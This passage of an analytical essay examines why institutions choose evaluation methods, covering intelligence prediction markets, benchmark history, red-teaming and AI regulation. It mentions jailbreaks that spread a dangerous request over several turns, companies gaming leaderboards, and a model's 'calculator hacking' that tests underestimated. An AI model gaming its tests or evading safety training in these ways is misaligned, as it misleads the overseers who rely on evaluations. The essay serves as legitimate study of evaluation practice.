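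The answers about accuracy suggest that analysts may have ignored the platforms because they didn't know the method was accurate, rather than because it wasn't respectable. One analyst said of the platforms, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had taken the participants for bored colleagues without a real job. Another interviewee thought that showing the tool worked would do more than anything else to make it popular. If lack of awareness was the problem, the remedy is publicity, and the agencies' leaders are more to blame than their analysts, because Stastny and Lehner published their results two years before the funding ended.

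Only two people were counted as raising transparency, the objection that a market price comes with no reasons. This counts against the most sympathetic explanation of institutional caution, that officials need reasons they can examine and contest. But the count is probably too low. A third interviewee said that readers of intelligence struggled with probabilities that came without the logic behind them, and the researchers discuss this answer under lack of interest. When they asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted an account of the method.

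The wording of the main question limits all these figures. The researchers asked for advice on how to make sure that new forecasting initiatives "get past the R&D stage and become more permanent programs". People may recommend a champion because champions are useful to any programme, not because the lack of one ended this programme. The coding was also permissive, since an answer counted towards an explanation if any of the three researchers thought it related.

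The sample is small and skewed towards people who favour forecasting. It includes few of the analysts who ignored the market. The researchers started with people connected with the market, the Good Judgment Project or their own academic work, then followed up those people's suggestions. All three researchers had published with the project's leaders. They argue, fairly, that enthusiasts can still be right about why others held back, but enthusiasts are likely to have less respect for their colleagues' indifference. Interviewees who spoke of fear usually attributed it to somebody else, such as middle managers, and few people in any organisation would say that they chose a worse method to protect themselves.

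### When a better probability changes a decision

One interviewee defended the lack of interest on substantive grounds, arguing that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose an ambassador fears a coup. Evacuating the staff means a loss of 1 unit, and leaving them in place means a loss of 10 if the coup happens. The expected loss from staying is 10 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of a coup, so evacuation is worthwhile when *p* is above 10%. The ambassador should evacuate at both 20% and 40%, so a forecast that distinguishes them wouldn't change the decision.

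If evacuation costs 3 units, the threshold rises to 30% and the same forecast determines whether to evacuate. Staying has an expected cost of 4 units at a 40% risk and 2 units at 20%, so evacuating is better only in the first case. Officials can therefore be right to ignore a more accurate method when the probabilities they face are far from the threshold, but to know this they need some idea of where the threshold is.

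*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, a post by a former adviser at the British Treasury, supports a milder version of the defence. According to the post, decision-makers don't care about being 2% more accurate than a rival, but they benefit when numbers reveal that two people in the same meeting are 40 percentage points apart, a disagreement that words like "likely" can hide. This is a reason to use numerical forecasts, but not to pay extra for the most accurate ones.

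Others in the field disagree that policymakers have no use for probabilities. Jackisch (2026), writing from the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, argues in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* that intelligence customers require a single usable probability. The paper proposes starting from how often similar events have happened and adjusting towards the analyst's own judgement, with a larger adjustment the more confident the analyst is. Customers may well want a probability from an analyst they trust but ignore one from a crowd. If so, the lack of interest in probabilities that Samotin and colleagues recorded was partly a response to who was offering them.

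Britain's experience suggests that intelligence agencies are not inherently opposed to crowd forecasting. The British government set up its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, to make its intelligence analysis more rigorous. INFER (2023) announced that the platform had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023 and had agreed to compare results with an American programme on identical questions. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an official body, ran Cosmic Bazaar, which gave it the institutional home that the American market lacked. The American market had twice as many forecasters, and the number of forecasters doesn't show whether the forecasts changed any decisions.

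The US National Intelligence Council announced another crowd-forecasting pilot after earlier attempts had "foundered for bureaucratic reasons", in the words of Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*. In *Intelligence After Next*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Stratman, Patel and Scannell urge US intelligence agencies to adopt a crowd-forecasting platform, partly to find out whether their judgements are becoming more accurate.

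### What AI practitioners think of their tests

Benchmarks are the opposite case, since almost everyone uses them and many users doubt them. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them (*More than Marketing?*, September 2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Models and tests have changed a great deal since, but the interviews remain useful because they separate what people report from what they rely on.

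All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers treated a better score as success in itself, and one said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark would not get published. People in products and policy were more sceptical. A very bad score could end a project, which one engineer called a "hammer blow", but a good score was not enough to launch a model. One software developer had never seen anybody base a critical decision, including whether to launch, on a benchmark.

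Hardy and colleagues compared these answers with a standard theory that people adopt a new technology if they expect it to perform well, find it easy to use, believe that people who matter to them want them to use it, and have the support to run it. Benchmarks did well on everything except expected performance. The product and policy staff found them convenient and widely accepted but thought they gave too little information about real use.

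The claim about respectability therefore looks stronger for the evaluations companies cite than for those they use to make decisions. At launch, the interviewees preferred tests built around their own product, or trying the model by hand, because they considered these methods more accurate, even though outsiders would find the results harder to compare. For example, a medical researcher had found that scores on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to clinical settings. Another interviewee said that public safety tests didn't fit because the company defined safety by its own policy.

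This evidence doesn't show that the in-house methods were more accurate. The interviewees judged them by whether they resembled real use, which is sensible but doesn't test them against what happened after release. One defended "vibes-based evaluation", meaning an impression formed by talking to the model, arguing that new kinds of model don't make it obsolete. Engineers' doubts are also not evidence of what executives did with the scores. Hardy and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, referrals and social media, so the sample may over-represent people with complaints.

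Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The interviewees' professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw red-teaming as open-ended exploration or as sorting replies into categories. Some had begun by watching users get around models' safety training, and others wanted to fill a technical or regulatory gap. They wrote prompts from scratch, collected them from people's interactions with models or reused existing datasets.

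The practitioners tended to define risk without accounting for the user, the setting or how a conversation developed over several turns. These omissions make tests less accurate, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in one message can grant it when it is spread over ten. But the interviews offer little evidence that concern for reputation explains them. Practitioners' training and the supply of ready-made data can produce a narrow test without anybody seeking protection, which is closer to DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that current practice favours harms that are easy to measure, relevant to compliance or publicly controversial, but they base this on earlier literature and not on what the 22 practitioners told them.

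### Managers who knowingly choose the second-best option

Surveys of defensive decisions come closer to measuring reputational safety directly. A decision is defensive if a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another that offers more personal protection. For *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a public administration about the ten most important decisions each had made in the past year. On average, 2.5 of the ten were defensive, and defensive decisions were widespread at every level of the hierarchy.

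A quarter is a high proportion for important decisions, and people may under-report conduct that reflects badly on them. But the managers thought they had put the organisation first in the other three-quarters. The survey falls far short of showing that fear of blame explains every choice of an AI test. It covered managers from one organisation and decisions of all kinds, not just the choice of an evaluation method.

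Fear of lawsuits has a similar effect in medicine. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 American physicians in 2005, and 93% reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests because a patient might sue. This figure can't be compared with the managers' 2.5 in ten, because it counts doctors who ever did this, not how often they did it. But it is evidence that professionals will choose a procedure to protect themselves legally when they don't think the patient needs it.

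How much managers protect themselves seems to depend on how their organisation treats mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019), a summary of the survey of 950 managers, attributes defensive decisions to a negative error culture and a lack of open communication. A survey can't prove this, since frightened managers may also describe their workplace more harshly. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues therefore ran a scenario experiment with 315 managers at a large organisation, reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (2025). Defensive choices rose when the scenario combined low psychological safety, meaning that people could not safely admit mistakes, with a leader who did not seem authentic. Either a safe atmosphere or an authentic leader was enough to prevent the increase.

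For AI evaluation, this implies that two laboratories under the same laws and with the same accuracy figures could choose different tests because their managers react differently to errors. The 2025 paper gives a first estimate that defensive decisions made the organisation miss opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. But responding to a written scenario doesn't put anyone's career at risk, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

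### Experiments on trust in algorithms

People sometimes turn down an accurate method even when they have no reputation to protect. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave participants forecasting tasks, such as predicting business students' performance from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how accurate it had been. Others made forecasts themselves, did both or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's next forecasts or on a human's.

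Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. The participants' own bonuses depended on the choice, and they had no boss or court to satisfy, so respectability can't explain the result.

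Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then revised their guess. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

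The two results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail. People may trust a formal method considerably at first, then lose that trust when they first see it make a mistake. That would hurt forecasting panels more than benchmarks, because a panel's errors are easier to see.

Logg and colleagues repeated the test with national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. The professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. They resemble the analysts who ignored the intelligence market, but only loosely, because that market's prices came from the analysts' colleagues rather than a machine.

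A small amount of control can restore people's willingness to use a model. In follow-up experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who could slightly adjust a model's forecasts chose it much more often than those who had to accept them unchanged. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. Managers seem to want the same freedom. *Forecasting Practices in US Corporations*, a survey of 500 firms from the 1990s, found that managers had become more familiar with quantitative methods but did not use them more, and that those who used them frequently adjusted the results by judgement. Managers mainly blamed the limited use on a lack of relevant data and low organisational support. Jackisch's proposal would give intelligence analysts a similar freedom by letting them move away from the base rate within limits, so it might succeed where the market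 failed.

Laboratory results about individuals can't be applied directly to institutions, which choose methods through committees, budgets and lawyers. These can correct one person's aversion or make it permanent. An intelligence agency could find out which happens by running the experiment on its own offices. It would give some offices the prediction market's accuracy record, others an instruction from a senior official to consult the market, others a promise that no forecast would count against anyone's career, and the rest nothing. If the record alone made analysts use the market, the main obstacle was that they hadn't known how accurate it was. If only the instruction worked, they had been waiting for the method to become respectable.

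## How benchmarks and red-teaming became standard practice

Many of the officials who discussed the intelligence agencies' prediction market thought it had needed a senior backer with a budget. Benchmarks had such a backer in the 1980s. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), then one of the main funders of AI research, paid researchers to compete on shared tests. Red-teaming came to AI later, through military planning and computer security. Each new group that adopted either method had its own reasons, and companies today publish benchmark scores for different reasons than DARPA had for using benchmarks.

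### A funder's means of comparison

Benchmarks began as tests of computer hardware, and according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) they were fairly common in computing by 1976. Hardy and colleagues cite an argument that government buyers needed them most, because public agencies had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private companies could settle for a cheaper, less rigorous check. A standard test therefore helped officials justify a purchase as well as choose a good product.

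*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA gave large grants to a few elite AI laboratories from the 1960s to the 1980s and hardly checked the results. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history DARPA commissioned, managers judged the work partly by how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted.

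Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funding was weak for most of the next 15 years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in which teams would write programs to transcribe unseen recordings. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Other histories credit the idea to Wayne or to Fred Jelinek of IBM. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) drew up the test procedures. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* included plans for testing with both recorded speech and live speakers.

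The first contest had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed explicit rules about language, while the company BBN's used statistics, an approach that theoretically minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, then won decisively against a larger field the following year. Everyone involved knew that counting correct words was a crude measure, since trivial words counted as much as crucial ones, but it settled a question that years of argument had not. In this case the legible method was also the more accurate one, and its result contradicted the experts with the highest standing.

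DARPA also gained protection from its critics. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. They repeat the linguist Mark Liberman's description of Wayne's project as "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A manager could answer Pierce's accusation with a chart of falling error rates, which made the programme's progress easy to see and protected its reputation. The chart was reassuring only because the programs being tested really were making fewer errors.

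### A researcher's publishable result

Researchers disliked the tests at first, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade, but they had good reasons to take part. *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010), a blog post by a former programme manager, explains that groups without a grant could enter if they followed the same rules and let an independent judge, usually NIST, score their results. A good result raised their chances of getting DARPA money later, and they could publish it to attract other funders. The contests also helped managers weed out bidders who lacked the resources to compete, so they favoured wealthier groups as well as those with good ideas.

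Participants then found a use for the tests unrelated to funding. A researcher could change a program, rerun the test and keep the change if the score rose. According to Church and Hestness, people who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour.

Benchmarks soon spread beyond DARPA's contests. In 1993 Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for anyone working on computer vision. Conferences started competitions, and companies began to sponsor them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the later ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted about a million images into 1,000 categories.

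Journals and conferences changed their standards too. Church and Hestness recall that few papers on language technology had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. Reviewers had tended to favour papers from their own theoretical school, so a good score helped outsiders get a fairer hearing. Koch and Peterson report that the leading machine-learning venues later came to treat a record score as almost a condition of acceptance. Tables of final accuracy also largely replaced the useful graphs that papers had often included of how accuracy grew with the number of training examples, and it became harder for researchers to get credit for a program that learned from little data.

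Porter's theory that distrust makes people turn to numbers fits part of this history. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a small, "higher trust" community that worked without standard measures. One of them dated DARPA's demand to "show me the metrics" to the arrival of a new director in 2001, well after the speech contests began, so the agency probably became stricter about metrics at different times in different programmes. Information retrieval, the study of search, is a counterexample. According to Church and Hestness, the field had promoted shared tests since the 1960s, and at one time almost everyone at its main conference was a student, or a student's student, of one of two people. Its members presumably trusted each other but still used numbers, perhaps because it is fairly easy to tell whether a search has found the right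 document.

Researchers sometimes asked whether a measure was valid before adopting it. BLEU, a score for machine translation introduced in 2002, compares a program's output with several human translations. Its inventors published evidence that it correlated strongly with people's ratings, and Church and Hestness consider it far better than earlier measures. Sponsors also noticed that systems did much worse on their real tasks than in academic contests. Funding agencies kept the contests but tried to make the results better predict performance on real tasks, for example by adding "surprise" languages.

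### A company's marketing

By the late 1980s, computer makers had learned that buyers wanted a single number. John Mashey, a founder of the hardware benchmark SPEC, explained that too many figures overwhelmed buyers. SPEC therefore scored each machine by the geometric mean of its speed-ups over a reference computer. A machine that ran one program four times as fast as the reference and another at the same speed would score √(4 × 1) = 2. Buyers could still look up the separate results.

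AI companies now use benchmark scores in the same way when they launch a model, and a high score can be very valuable to them. Three disputes show how companies have pursued high scores, and how much the disputes harmed the benchmarks.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing users two anonymous replies and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some providers test several private versions of a model at once without having to release or identify them. Meta did this shortly before it launched Llama 4. The practice can raise a score even when the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten such versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average, while a rival that submits one version gets no such boost. Guha and colleagues add that commercial models received more user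 feedback than open-source ones, which helped their developers tailor models to the site, and that the version Meta entered differed from the one it released.

The second dispute concerned MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Google's Gemini beat GPT-4 on it only because Google had used a non-standard prompting technique. The problem was that Google could choose how to administer the test and advertise the result, not that the questions were flawed. Most readers would have assumed the two scores were comparable.

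In the third case, the benchmark's independence was in doubt. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking score on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems Epoch AI had paid mathematicians to write. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that both organisations had agreed to keep this secret until o3's launch, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. They give no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. But readers of the announcement didn't know about the conflict of interest, so they couldn't take it into account when judging the score.

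Two of these benchmarks clearly kept their standing. Guha and colleagues knew about the private testing and still described Chatbot Arena as widely used and often cited in marketing. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began after the news about FrontierMath's funding and chose that benchmark for its forecasts. This was reasonable, because secret funding does not make the problems easier and an outsider can test other companies' models on them. MMLU is weaker evidence, because the dispute gave people a reason to distrust Google's comparison but little reason to abandon the test.

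### Branford and Kraft's explanation

Branford and Kraft argue that measurement quality alone cannot explain the authority of benchmarks. Critics have documented many flaws, including vague definitions, biased questions and training data that contain the answers. Yet wider knowledge of these flaws does not seem to have made benchmarks less important or companies less eager to advertise their scores.

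Branford and Kraft's explanation is that benchmarks hold the field together. A laboratory that tops a leaderboard wins citations, downloads and public trust, which encourages others to compete on the same test. Colleagues may overlook the work of a researcher who refuses to compete. Journalists and regulators rely on the scores because everyone reports them. They borrow the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which many individually defensible choices add up to a harmful system that nobody planned. On this account, a benchmark could keep its authority even if most of its users privately doubted it, much as the product and policy staff in Hardy and colleagues' interviews did.

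This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that institutions prefer a respectable method to an accurate one. Branford and Kraft themselves say that benchmarks persist partly because there is no better alternative. People can sensibly keep using a poor test if the others are worse, so a benchmark's authority may depend on how accurate it is compared with its rivals. Branford and Kraft also don't measure how much institutions relied on benchmarks before and after the criticism. They give evidence that a few elite institutions create most of the influential benchmarks, but this may be because those institutions have more prestige, better benchmarks or both.

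### From war games to an executive order

Red-teaming grew out of military war games, where one group played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the idea back hundreds of years and the name to the 1960s, when the US military used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security specialists later took up the practice, simulating attacks on their own networks, and the US Department of Defense eventually wrote a guide to it, according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues.

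Militaries that adopted red-teaming wanted to hear bad news because a real enemy would exploit any weakness they missed. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from this tradition that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about the vulnerabilities they know of. The warning applies equally to AI companies, because once a red-team exercise counts as proof of good conduct, a developer has a reason to want it to find few faults.

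AI laboratories were using red-teaming before any government asked them to. DeepMind automated attacks on its Gopher model using language models. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack an early model and published 38,961 of the attacks for others to use. Experts spent months testing GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Laboratories described such work in the forerunners of today's system cards, which let them show outsiders that they had looked for harm.

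Red-teaming became a public event in August 2023, when attendees at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make several companies' models misbehave. The organisers announced it as the largest public exercise of its kind. A journalist can understand such an event far more easily than a confidential report from a few biologists, but the format made deep testing difficult. Participants reached the models only through a standard interface and had time for a single task. Feffer and colleagues found that people in crowdsourced exercises like this tended to look where harmful replies were easy to get, so risks that were harder to elicit could go untested.

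Two months later, President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. The order required the Secretary of Commerce and other officials to develop red-teaming guidelines, including procedures for the developers of powerful models. Its definition of red-teaming, which NIST's glossary still uses in much the same words, did not specify which flaws mattered, who should look for them or what should happen afterwards. The government has since revoked the order, as Eriksson and colleagues note.

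### What people called red-teaming

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and "jailbreaking" (getting around a model's safety training) and sorted them by method to test how settled the term "red-teaming" was.

| Approach | What the testers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | People write prompts and read the replies | 20 |
| Manual with AI help | An AI model also writes prompts or looks for bad replies | 42 |
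| Algorithmic search | A program keeps altering a prompt until the model fails | 14 |
| Targeted attack | Testers exploit a particular weak point, such as the training data or an uncommon language | 28 |

In 69 of the papers, researchers looked only for outputs that people might disagree about, such as violent images or possible hate speech. In 19, they looked only for outputs that nobody would defend, such as leaked private information. These counts cover only research papers, so they don't show how laboratories divide their own effort.

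Red-teaming is such a broad term that almost everyone could support it without agreeing on what to do. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents at leading AI laboratories agreed that such laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. When NIST asked for comments on red-teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted more concrete guidance. They may have wanted to do it better, or to have an official procedure they could later show they had followed.

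The researchers also examined six exercises, the one at DEF CON and five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Reports on only three gave specific examples of harmful output, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the faults. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

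The finding that no exercise stopped a release is weaker evidence against red-teaming than it seems. Feffer and colleagues drew their cases from public reports, and a company that abandoned a model after red-teaming might never have published one. Developers can also fix many faults without cancelling a launch. Still, the researchers point to a conflict of interest that would produce the same result. A company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it.

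### The case that both methods were simply useful

A simpler explanation for the success of both methods is that they helped developers build better systems. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers regard benchmarks as cheap and quick. A laboratory can start red-teaming with only a model and some people willing to probe it for failures. An internal prediction market needs many regular participants and an office to run it, so it would have spread more slowly even if nobody had worried about blame.

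Benchmarks also worked better than statistical theory suggested they should. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, because a test loses its value when people repeatedly adjust their systems to it. Machine-learning researchers instead put their tests on the internet for everyone to use. Progress on ImageNet was nevertheless real, and the contest helped start the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. Red-teaming was also useful in practice, since in all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

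As models mastered established benchmarks, researchers wrote harder ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Defenders of benchmarks can cite this as evidence that the field cares about accuracy, but a company would want a harder test even if it cared only about marketing, because a score stops being impressive once every rival has it too. Better evidence would be a developer dropping a test because it had become misleading, even though models could still improve on it. OpenAI came close when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, and published an analysis showing that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. However, the best score had already passed 80% by the end of 2025, so the company gave up little by dropping the test.

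### What the order of events reveals

Some proposed causes came too late to explain how these practices began. Marketing cannot explain why DARPA held a speech contest in 1987, and the 2023 executive order cannot explain why laboratories began red-teaming, because all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases came before it. The order's later revocation does not show whether American legal standing sustained red-teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues still described red-teaming as an emerging standard practice in 2026, but they also note that the EU had by then written it into its AI Act, which gave developers a legal reason to continue.

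*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the principles behind DARPA's contests to a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition. Their merit alone had not been enough to make them the norm in AI, which happened nearly thirty years later, when an agency with money and authority backed them. The lack of a powerful sponsor was not the only obstacle, since statistical speech programs had also been waiting for faster computers and more data. Early shared tests in information retrieval suggest that a field could adopt the method without the kind of pressure DARPA put on speech researchers.

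Causes that were present at the same time are much harder to separate. DARPA's contests gave the agency accurate information and a defence against its critics, and no document can show whether either would have been enough by itself. We can tell which motive is stronger only when the two favour different choices. That may soon happen with the Perspective API, an online service that scores the toxicity of text. Branford and Kraft report that researchers adopted it as a standard despite its known biases, and that it will soon close. Everyone who relies on it will then need another scorer. The scorer that agrees best with human judgement may not produce the results that are easiest to compare with earlier papers, and users will then have to decide which they value more.

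## What laws and standards ask of an evaluation

A law can make an evaluation method respectable more directly than a conference or product launch can, because courts and regulators may accept use of the method as evidence that a company behaved properly. How much protection the company gets, and for what, depends on the law's wording. The most important points are which methods the law specifies, whether it requires evidence that they predict anything, what legal benefit a company gets from using them, and whether a bad result can stop a release.

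### The AI Act and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. "Accuracy" here means how often the system answers correctly, not how well the tests predicted its behaviour in use. Once the system is on the market, the provider must collect data on its performance and check that it still complies with the Act. The provider could also use this data to check how well its tests predicted the system's behaviour, but the Act doesn't require that.

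The main legal benefit of following a European standard is the "presumption of conformity". European standards bodies write technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the system but have to show what is wrong with it. A company that uses another method, even a more accurate one, must itself justify the choice.

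The benefit is even larger for biometric systems. A provider may choose to assess its own system only if it applies the harmonised standards in full; otherwise, an outside body must assess the system before sale. Following the standards can therefore remove an independent check, whether or not anyone has shown that they predict how the system will behave. Allowing self-assessment is reasonable if the standards are good, and it gives the people who write them a great deal of influence over safety.

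Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The requirements to be standardised and to reflect the state of the art can conflict. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations was arguably the state of the art for predicting common misbehaviour when OpenAI published it in July 2026, but no standards body had adopted it. A cautious lawyer would probably still advise running the familiar tests, and might see little legal reason to add the new one.

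The Act doesn't require these developers to obtain a licence before release. The Commission can later demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines. A bad test result therefore has legal effect mainly when the developer acts on it or the Commission intervenes after release.

### The code of practice and its forecasts

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that describes how developers can meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, while other developers must demonstrate it by other adequate means. Reliance on the code is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because following the code is not conclusive evidence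 of compliance.

The safety chapter gives developers a wide choice of methods, such as question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Replaying conversations could qualify as a simulation, so little in the code would stop a developer from using the most accurate method available.

The code also comes closer than the Act to demanding predictive validity. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations have "external validity", meaning that the results are a good proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. But a developer may show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from real use, without comparing its results with what the model later did. Such documentation can reveal obvious weaknesses, such as prompts that no user would write, but it would not have revealed an error like OpenAI's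 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking.

The code also requires forecasting. A signatory that has defined risk tiers must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and combined forecasts from several developers. The signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Because the code has legal weight, this requirement is an exception to the charge that institutions ignore forecasting.

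However, the requirement does not oblige anyone to score the estimates. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within a year, then reaches it in eight months. Its Brier score is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50%. The EU's AI Office, which receives the developers' safety frameworks, could calculate these scores across companies and years to learn whose estimates to trust. This may be harder for the public, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only in some circumstances.

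The estimates will probably need checking. Forecasters in the 2025 survey did slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its own risk grades. A developer knows more about its plans than those forecasters did, but it also defines the tiers, decides when a model has reached one, and may prefer not to announce that a dangerous model is close.

Under the code, a bad evaluation result can stop a release. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures that may include keeping the model off the market. They write the acceptance criteria themselves. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use words such as "unlikely", which nobody can score for accuracy. American intelligence reports had the same weakness.

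### Management standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The organisation chooses its own tests, but its methods of measurement must give "valid results", and it must define and document how it will check its AI systems. An outside certifier can then confirm that the management system meets the standard.

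A certificate does not establish that a particular model is safe. A company could choose a benchmark to test for one kind of misuse, run it properly, record the result and keep its certificate even if the benchmark predicted very little. Power describes this pattern in auditing. Management standards exist to stop people forgetting tasks and losing records, though, and they may do that well.

Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 gives no general legal protection by itself. Under the EU's AI Act, an international standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it. But Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, made compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework one of the conditions of a defence.

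NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Under "measure", organisations should document how far their results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed a system, and should evaluate whether their metrics and testing processes are effective. Under "manage", they should decide whether to proceed with development or deployment. An organisation that followed this guidance seriously would have to find out whether its tests work. But the framework has no official certificate, and nobody inspects organisations that claim to follow it.

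### The defence in Texas

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance. It prohibits developing or using AI for certain purposes, including intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves. The state attorney general can sue violators. A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following state agencies' guidelines. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

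To have a complete defence under the Texas law, a company must have found the problem as well as followed the NIST document, though summaries of the law sometimes imply that following the document is enough. A written list of faults from red-teaming could therefore help a company avoid liability to the state, even though the same list could hurt it in an ordinary lawsuit. The defence applies only to the attorney general's action under this law and doesn't prevent an injured person from suing on other grounds.

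Under the law, red-teaming that happens to find the relevant violation counts just as much if it is poor at finding faults in general. One merit of the defence is that a company gets nothing from a test that never finds anything.

The NIST profile named in the Texas law also warns that tests before deployment may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. A company that followed the profile closely would look for evidence of whether its own tests have these problems. But the legal standard is substantial compliance with a long document of suggested actions, and a company could probably meet it while doing little about this warning.

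### What California's SB 53 makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), large developers must publish a framework describing their governance, how they align with recognised risk-management standards, and how they identify, assess and reduce major risks. They must also report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A California Assembly committee analysis calls this a "light-touch approach".

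SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test or require evidence that a developer's chosen tests predict harm. It has no general defence for companies that comply. Its main penalty is civil, and the California attorney general enforces it. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. A bad result can therefore stop a release if the company has promised not to release a model that exceeds some threshold, but without such a promise, the release wouldn't break that kind of commitment. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, even though the public has reason to want precise ones.

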